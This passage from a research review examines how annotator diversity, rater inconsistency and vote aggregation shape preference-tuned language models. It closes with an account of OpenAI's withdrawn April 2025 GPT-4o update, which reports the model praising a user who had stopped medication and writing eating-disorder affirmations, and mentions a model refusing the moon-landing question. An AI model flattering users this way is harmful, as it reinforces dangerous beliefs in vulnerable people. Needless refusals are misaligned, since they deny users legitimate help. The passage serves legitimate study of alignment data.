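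Groups can also be strict about different things, and these differences cancel out in an average. Raters from secular, self-expressive countries saw no harm in the attack on the Church, but 11 out of 15 objected to a post that praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Only one of the five raters from secular countries with survival values objected to that post. On borderline items, a tiny gap can change the majority verdict, for example if 52% of one group object but only 48% of another do.

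Borderline items also make the 10% figure uncertain. The method accepts as few as three ratings per quadrant. If two quadrants have the same 30% rate of objection and three raters each, chance alone will make an item look culturally sensitive 17% of the time. Most items in the large datasets have more than three ratings per quadrant, but when the researchers required S to be above 0.7, the overall share fell to about 3%. For most datasets with graded scales, they also treated any score other than "completely safe" as an objection, so mild doubts counted as much as strong ones.

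The 10% is a share of all items, though Saakyan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of unsafe items.

### What this means for recruiting by quota

A quota for age, gender and ethnicity within one country would miss many of these objections. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting by cultural quadrant as well. This would help, but a quota for the whole pool doesn't guarantee that each item is shown to the people who would object to it. If a group makes up 10% of the pool and each item gets three labels, someone from that group will see only about 27% of the items.

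Majority voting can still discard the objection. In the Catholic Church example, 5 of the 13 raters objected, so a pooled vote would label the comment harmless. To benefit from a more varied pool, a developer has to compare the groups' verdicts before combining them, which requires several raters from each group for every item it checks.

People from the same country don't always agree either. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set on local laws and customs in six Asian countries and territories. Each prompt pairs a short question with a picture, for example "Should I gift this?" with a photo of a clock. A clock is physically harmless, but giving one is taboo in Chinese culture because the phrase for it sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Three local annotators judged each answer twice, once for safety and once for cultural appropriateness.

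The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea, it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. That difference may not be due to language, because a contractor's annotators rated the English answers and members of the research team rated the Korean ones. The groups were also small, with four annotators for each language in India. Still, the low figures outside Korea suggest that one or two people can't reliably represent a country.

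Quotas also define culture crudely. The quadrants group Confucian and Orthodox European countries together and give everyone in a country the same position on the map. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which individual moral values predicted safety ratings better than demographic groups did. Asking annotators about their values would be more direct, but it costs more and raises privacy concerns.

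### Whether AI models can stand in for missing raters

Hiring people in many countries is expensive, so a developer might ask a language model to answer in their place. Saakyan and colleagues tested this with four small models. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to predict each quadrant's verdicts, and asked Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to imitate raters from each quadrant.

The models did better than a rule that calls everything unsafe on DICES-990 and on CREHate, a collection of texts that people in five countries had rated for toxicity. They did not do so consistently on D3, the only test set with ratings from all four quadrants. For two of those quadrants, every model did about as badly as the rule or worse. Larger models might do better, but these results give developers no reason to assume so.

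Models were somewhat better at finding items that need a more varied group of human raters. After training on D3, Gemma had to separate culturally sensitive items from an equal number that every quadrant considered safe. Its F1 score was 0.72, modestly above the 0.67 it would get by flagging every item. Sensitive items would be much rarer in ordinary data than in this balanced test.

Consulting several models may not restore the missing variety. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote roughly 2,300 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions and asked ten people to choose one in each. They also asked 25 models for advice. Even on dilemmas where people split evenly, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90% of the time. Ten models from different families agreed with one another in at least 83% of their answers.

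The study suggests that a panel of AI judges can look unanimous on questions that divide people. However, these models were giving advice and were told to commit to one action, so the study doesn't show how they would behave if asked to imitate a particular group.

Models do better when the task is to apply written definitions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models and 165 US crowdworkers labelled texts from earlier research. The models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while the crowdworkers agreed with the coders less often. This is consistent with the results on cultural quadrants, because applying a codebook resembles Coyne's "extension" role, while reporting what people in another culture find offensive requires evidence about those people.

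### The same person, asked again

All these studies treat a rating as a sign of what the rater thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research dating back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people may have no opinion but answer anyway to be cooperative. Others care about the subject but form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

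In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The second case is easier to understand, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

To measure how often people rate similar items inconsistently, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They used a language model to turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and calculated the similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They counted a pair as inconsistent if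 its two scores differed by at least 15 points.

By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures are rough estimates of how often people contradict themselves. In a robustness check on PRISM with the same 0.9 threshold, the researchers counted almost 44,000 similar pairs, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. The larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

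The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores for four of them. In one, the second prompt asked for a much more graphic story about animal abuse. The other three pairs are better evidence because the wording changed but the request stayed the same. In those three, the two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

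Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave different scores to an identical prompt and answer from the same model. They attributed 57% to the person having no real opinion, 32% to opinions formed on the spot and 9% to confusion or carelessness. In the one remaining case, they thought the person had a real but unsettled view.

These proportions depend on the researchers' judgement of which subjects people could plausibly have opinions about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as lacking an opinion. Context could also explain some of these cases. The researchers matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but a polite "You're welcome" may deserve a lower score after a useless conversation than after a helpful one.

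### Whether unstable raters shift the result

If people's inconsistencies were random, they would largely cancel out in a big dataset. The earlier finding that inconsistent annotators judge harm more leniently suggests otherwise, but it relies on a different measure:

inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within one harm theme / variance in a random set of that person's scores

A value near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much, or 6.6 points.

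Another weakness of the measure is that it gives a low value to an annotator who scores every prompt about self-harm at 95, and a higher value to one who distinguishes a plea for help from a request for methods. The "consistent" half may therefore include people with blanket views, which could be why that half sees more harm. A developer who kept only that half's labels might get a model that refuses too much.

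Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Panels of consistent annotators reached the opposite verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. The result shows that a small panel's verdict depends on who is on it, but it doesn't show which verdicts are right.

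Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent annotators. Age, education, income, politics, religion and personality barely predicted inconsistency among 97 annotators. The harm theme accounted for more than four times as much of the variance in inconsistency as the annotator did, so the same person may be consistent on one theme and inconsistent on another. With so few people, the analysis could have missed small effects, but it doesn't support using demographic quotas to make labels more stable.

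A simpler explanation for these results is that some annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and subject. Both points suggest that carelessness isn't the whole explanation, but someone can pass an attention check and still rush through the next greeting.

The researchers also argue that a better statistical model of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because labels from people without an opinion should be dropped, while labels from people swayed by wording may still contain useful information. They accept that the effect on finished models is unknown, and they did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

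### How stable are comparisons?

Preference tuning usually relies on choices between two answers, and a person who uses a 100-point scale erratically might still choose consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

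Participants preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This difference is plausible but could be due to chance in a sample this small. The overall rate is also uncertain by at least 11 percentage points in either direction. Participants could answer "about the same", so those whose ratings didn't match had not necessarily reversed their preference.

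A rate of 68% would still matter if it held more widely. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability q each time. Two choices then match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

An annotator who picks their preferred response 80% of the time, independently on each viewing, will make the same choice twice only 68% of the time. Two equally consistent people with the same tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. The agreement rates for InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant were 73% and 63%, so unstable choices could account for much of the disagreement that looks like a conflict of values, though the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison. A developer can't tell how divided its annotators are until it knows how often each one repeats their own choice.

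### Repeated items and questions with known answers

A developer can measure how consistently each annotator labels by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank careful annotators. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

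Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare repeats with the usual practice of having an expert check a sample of labels. In their model, an annotator judges carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The chance that the annotator's label matches the expert's is

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(e − 1/2)

where p is the chance that a careful annotator picks answer A and e is the chance that the expert does. The chance that the annotator's two labels for a repeated item match is

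1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how unstable a careful person's choices are.

Suppose the items are close calls, with p and e both 0.6. An annotator who is always careful matches the expert 52% of the time, and one who is careful 80% of the time matches 51.6% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take more than 100,000 checks. If δ is 0.1, their rates on repeated items are 95% and 86%, and about 90 repeats would be enough.

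That advantage depends on careful annotators being consistent. If even the most careful annotators matched their own earlier labels only 68% of the time, as in the three-day test, the two rates would be 68% and 64%, and the developer would need about 1,500 repeats. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated error rates for real preference datasets to compare the methods, but they assumed values for δ instead of measuring annotators' consistency.

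Repeating a comparison also can't reveal a steady bias. An annotator who always picks the longer or more flattering answer will still look consistent. So will one who always picks the answer on the left, unless the developer swaps the answers' positions the second time.

Another common check is to hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two versions with 90 people on the recruitment platform Prolific. Each person made nine comparisons, including two checks, and could earn a bonus by getting both checks right. For half the participants, the checks contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select Response 1". For the others, they were ordinary comparisons for which a reward model predicted the answer with near certainty.

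The hidden checks separated good annotators from poor ones slightly better than the checks with open instructions. People who passed the hidden checks were right on 92.2% of the other questions, while those who failed were right on 81.1%. With open instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The sample was small, so the difference between the two versions may be due to chance, but it makes sense that people pay more attention when they are told that a question is a test.

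Checks work best on questions with clear answers, and here a reward model was used to determine which answers were clear. The model was trained on earlier annotators' judgements, so people who disagree with those annotators for good reasons may fail the checks. On questions of taste or values, this would narrow the pool of annotators in the same way as OpenAI's screening against its researchers' labels.

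Bonuses create another difficulty because they give annotators an incentive to do just enough to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that even someone who works at exactly the level the company wants will then sometimes fail by bad luck. With n checks, the lowest achievable risk of such a failure shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 checks to 100 cuts it by a factor of only about 2.4.

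### Annotators who use AI

These checks could also miss annotators who secretly ask a chatbot for the answer. A chatbot may answer more consistently than a tired person and should easily answer questions that another model rates as clear. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. The rate for preference labels may be lower, because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one. But some people may not admit to using AI when a client forbids it.

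Undisclosed AI use could undo the benefits of careful recruiting. In the care-home example, a model tuned on labels from an equally split pool gave the answer about independence 27% of the time. Suppose 34% of the annotators in each group instead asked a chatbot that always preferred independence. The labels would then favour that answer 65% of the time, and the tuned model would give it 99.8% of the time, even though the developer's records would still show a balanced pool.

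Banning annotators from using AI outright also has a drawback, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* reported its largest improvement when annotators could use search engines and language models. That kind of help is most useful for checking facts. When a developer wants to know what people in a particular community find offensive, an annotator who passes on a chatbot's opinion adds nothing the developer couldn't get directly from the chatbot.

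## Training experiments that change the annotators or the handling of disagreement

Differences between annotators affect users only if they change how the trained model behaves. Researchers have tested whether they do by training models on ratings from single social groups, combining the same ratings in different ways, and varying the answers being compared. Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked members of the public to help shape the written rules for their models.

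### Training on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. To get varied answers, the researchers used a model without safety filters and sometimes told it to reply as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings in all.

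Men gave lower toxicity ratings than women. Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the answers than liberals did, and Black participants saw more than White participants. Ali and colleagues write that men rated the answers as 18% less toxic, but this figure refers to odds. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. The 44% difference between Black and White participants on emotional awareness also refers to odds. If half of White participants saw emotional awareness in an answer, about 59% of Black participants would.

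The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings separately. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers, and the differences below are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
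| White participants' instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |

Changing who does the rating can therefore change a model's answers. It is harder to judge whether the change is an improvement, because GPT-4o-mini scored every model using the same definition of each quality. Black participants might have found the model trained on their ratings more emotionally aware, and it would still have received the lower score. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whose idea of emotional awareness a model should follow.

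All seven models learned from the same people, so agreement between the models doesn't show that other Black or White participants would have produced the same difference. The study had only 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Because each person rated five answers drawn at random, the two groups also rated partly different answers. The researchers could have estimated how large a difference chance alone would produce by splitting the White participants into two random halves and training on each.

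### What to do when raters disagree

About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed on 85% of them. Ali and colleagues tested five ways of handling this disagreement, using the toxicity ratings. They don't report the size of each training set, but it can be estimated from the study's 5,475 ratings and 1,761 answers. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 1, and changes are relative to the same models before tuning.

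| Treatment of disagreement | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

Averaging achieved 95% of the largest reduction in toxicity with about a third as many labels. It reduced toxicity about 1.5 times as much as majority voting or using a single person's rating. Those two methods left the same number of labels as averaging, so the amount of data can't explain its advantage over them.

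A more likely explanation is that averages keep some information about intensity and cancel out some of the randomness. Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity at 1, 2 and 5. The average is 2.67, which rounds to 3. No rating has a majority, so majority voting picks 1, 2 or 5 at random. Two raters who disagree always produce such a tie. With so few raters and a five-point scale, majority voting often amounts to picking one person's rating, which may be why those two methods gave such similar results.

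Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and that disagreement is a useful signal. Their experiment can't distinguish minority perspectives from ordinary noise. When one of three raters disagrees with the other two, that rater may belong to a group with a distinct view, or may have given a rating they wouldn't repeat the next day. In the earlier 70/30 example, majority voting made the model favour the larger group's answer more strongly. This study can't confirm that effect either, because it measured how toxic the answers were, not which group's view they followed.

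The poor result for unanimous ratings is even harder to interpret because that training set was so small. Training on 260 labels picked at random from the averaged set would show whether having less data was enough to cause the poor result.

Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. It fell by 0.242 with the original five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with yes or no. This fits the theoretical result that choices between two answers lose information about how much people care. However, the researchers made the yes-or-no version by merging the original ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so it had less data as well as less detail.

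Toxicity depended more on how the researchers combined the ratings than on who gave them. The results from averaging and majority voting differed by 0.071, about twice the 0.035 difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Toxicity also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several new answers to the same prompt, cut it by only 0.020.

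Adding the second goal had a drawback. DPO on toxicity ratings alone cut toxicity by 0.243 and raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.084 from training on both.

All seven models were "uncensored" versions with weak safeguards, so their toxicity could fall a lot. It would probably fall much less in a chat model that rarely produces toxic text. The study also didn't test for sycophancy.

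### Answers too alike to reveal a preference

Even diverse annotators can't express their differences if all the candidate answers take the same approach. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious annotator has to pick one of them, and the model learns nothing about religious comfort from that choice.

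The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers were at opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and the last was a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B. 70% of the sets of answers used one of the two scales from the Inglehart-Welzel map (traditional to secular, or survival to self-expression).

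Zhang, Milli and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and a judge based on GPT-4o placed the answers on the same scales. People's average choices spread widely around the middle in every country. The models' English answers almost all fell on the secular and self-expressive side. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

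According to the study, the English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest score that any model had on each of the two scales and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers. The main analysis left out every case in which someone preferred the default Llama answer, and those cases are the most direct evidence that people are happy with a model's usual style.

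Chance also accounts for part of the spread among people, so the survey overstates how much they differ. If the two scales had equal numbers of prompts, each person made only about seven choices on each. Someone who picked at random among the three handwritten answers would typically score about 0.15 above or below the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores were steadier because they answered every prompt, and chance can't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

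This lean affects the data that developers collect. Developers usually produce candidate answers by sampling from a model several times independently, with some randomness in word choice. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers this way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one that stressed survival values, such as economic and physical security, 30% of the time. Increasing this randomness did not reliably widen the range of values.

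They propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one answer of a given kind makes another of that kind less likely. A simple way is to ask one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". With this instruction, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither.

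To test how this affects training, the researchers prepared three sets of candidate answers to prompts from PRISM. The first came from sampling Llama-3.3-70B repeatedly, the second contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third contained varied answers that Llama generated together. GPT-4o replaced the annotators and always picked the answer closer to one chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers then tuned two Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO.

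When the judge compared how well the models expressed the chosen value, those tuned on either set of independently sampled answers beat the originals only about half the time. Those tuned on the varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The judge consistently favoured the chosen value, so even a developer who recruited only people with traditional values might have failed to teach the model those values from PRISM's answers. Sampling independently from 21 models worked far worse than asking one model for varied answers.

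The same GPT-4o judge picked the training answers and scored the finished models. On a hand-labelled test, it was right 86% of the time about traditional and secular values and 78% of the time about survival and self-expression. Its errors matter little for the comparison between sampling methods, because every method used the same judge. But the experiment doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the new models. A model that has to write four contrasting answers may produce caricatures that a judge can easily tell apart but that the people portrayed might find insulting.

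The problem probably extends beyond cultural values. If every candidate answer praises the user, an annotator who dislikes flattery can't reject it. Developers could ask for answers that differ in how plainly they correct a mistake, though Zhang, Milli and colleagues didn't test this.

They did use their method to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each conversation, the first set of candidates consisted of three deliberately varied answers and one default answer from Llama. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

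### Rules written with the public

When an AI judge does the labelling, a developer can bring in other people's values by changing who writes the judge's rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues tried this at Anthropic with 1,002 US adults in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not in race, which the survey company didn't track. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

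Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and each statement received a consensus score:

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

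The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff score at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the judge, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. Suppose 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement. If the larger group makes up two thirds of the participants, overall support is 85%, but the score is 0.59 and the statement fails. The formula gives a small group as much weight as a large one, but only if the software identifies it as a group, so a religious minority spread across both groups would not have this protection.

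About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what the model should do instead of what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model with each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it.

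The paper is inconsistent about which model human raters found more harmful. The model with Anthropic's rules scored 22 points higher, which is presented in the text as a better score for harmlessness but labelled harmfulness in the table. Either way, the difference is small, because a 22-point lead on this scale (Elo, also used to rate chess players) means winning about 53% of comparisons.

The public rules also seemed to reduce some needless refusals. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with public rules explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. This is weak evidence because the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences between the models.

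On political opinion questions, the model with public rules appeared to refuse more often, and its answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans' opinions across the political spectrum. This may be what the public wanted, since participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and an impartial chatbot doesn't share their opinions. But a developer who judged success by how closely a model's answers match the public's opinions would count it as a failure.

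Because only the constitutions differed, the rules probably caused these changes. But the public's involvement may not have been essential. Anthropic's staff could have written "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible", and the judge would have applied it in the same way. Asking the public may produce different rules and give them more legitimacy, but this experiment doesn't show that a rule works better because the public wrote it. Huang and colleagues also didn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes the same gap in other research on such models.

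Participants agreed far more than Ali and colleagues' raters did. A typical statement split voters about 88% to 12%, excluding those who passed. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because Ali and colleagues counted a one-point difference on a five-point scale as disagreement. Still, people agree more easily that a chatbot should be respectful than on whether a particular answer is respectful. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is where the public's views may diverge most.

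OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked four answers to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI wrote three of the four answers to reflect different opinions, so the answers avoided some of the sameness that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found.

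A reasoning model then ranked the same answers using the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to the Spec.

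OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec in two ways. A model suggested revisions and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants', and a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some and putting off or rejecting others.

Two summaries, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), report that one change OpenAI adopted was to clarify that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither at that stage, citing the risk of large-scale political targeting for tailored content and the need for more research and safeguards for erotica.

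These may be sensible decisions, since participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people received similar ones. But in Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the public as a source of evidence and kept the authority for itself. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also reported no test of whether a model trained on the revised Spec behaved differently, so the effect on users is unknown. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

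Participants in the same project also wrote and rated criteria for good answers. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into about 15,000 rubric items for 986 prompts. The items sometimes conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one item is to include relevant Islamic context, and another is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The researchers therefore made a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated items for each prompt.

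The researchers tested both versions of the rubrics on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people as judges. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers first averaged people's rankings, the full version matched the order of 75% of pairs and the short version matched 76%.

Hitzig and colleagues take the small difference between the versions as a sign that the short one keeps most of the useful information. But an averaged ranking loses much of the disagreement, so it is a poor test of whether the short version leaves out minority views. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. A developer who trained a model on it could repeat the problem that a more varied pool of annotators was meant to solve.

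### A decisive test of pool diversity

None of these studies compared a model trained on labels from a mixed pool of annotators with one trained on labels from a uniform pool of the same size. Ali and colleagues came closest, but they compared one group with another. Their results show that changing the group can change the model, but not what happens when one model is trained on labels from several groups.

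In a decisive test, both pools would judge the same candidate answers to the same prompts, follow the same guidelines and provide the same number of labels. The answers would have to differ in ways that matter to the groups, or the experiment could fail for the reason Zhang, Milli and colleagues identified. Researchers would also need to repeat the whole procedure with new annotators from the same groups. If they repeated only the training, they could not tell a group's influence from that of the particular people they recruited.

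Researchers should test several mixtures of annotators, including some near an even split, and report the results for each group separately. In the 70/30 example, the minority had almost no influence on the tuned model, so a researcher who tested only that mixture might conclude that diversity makes no difference. They should also test each mixture with both averaging and majority voting, because the choice between them may determine whether a minority's labels have any effect.

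People from every group, excluding the annotators, should then compare the finished models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting that it prefers the mixed-pool model 55% of the time instead of 50%. They would also need separate tests for flattery, false claims and over-refusal, since Cheng and colleagues found that people can prefer answers that harm them.

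Community Alignment already provides some of the data needed, with more than 25,000 human choices on 2,582 prompts that each had at least ten annotators. If enough of those prompts have annotators from several groups, researchers could build mixed and uniform training sets from the same candidate answers without collecting new labels, and spend their budget on testing the finished models.

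## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, feedback from a huge and varied group of users, and staff who monitored the model's behaviour after release. The case is therefore a rough test of all three remedies in a real product.

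### From release to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the main account of the update. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

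OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

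These examples show that the model could give such answers, but not how often it did. People post the most striking answers they get, and some were trying to provoke a bad one.

### The suspected cause

When OpenAI updates ChatGPT, its staff test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them in one model. The reinforcement learning stage rewards answers for several qualities, such as being correct, following the Model Spec and pleasing users. The April update changed the handling of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

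OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company didn't explain what this signal consisted of.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose the old mix of rewards scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a plain one. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before tuning, and the penalty weight is 0.1, the tuned model flatters 12% of the time. Then suppose three changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.1. Any one alone raises the rate of flattery to 27%, an increase that a general test of quality could miss, but all three together raise it to 73%.

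Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are a risky reward for other reasons too. Users have no labelling guidelines, and they rate an answer before they know how its advice turned out. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The person who clicks has usually also written the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect reward models to become more sycophantic when that is the case.

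The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is suspected of contributing to the flattery, but its role has not been confirmed. OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and neither of its accounts describes retraining the model without that reward to see whether the flattery disappeared. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory feature worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so part of the behaviour may not have come from training.

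It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the clicks this way for the first time after collecting them for years, but OpenAI's first account describes them as a routine part of training. OpenAI may have used them in some other form before basing a separate reward signal on them.

### A controlled test of user reactions as a reward

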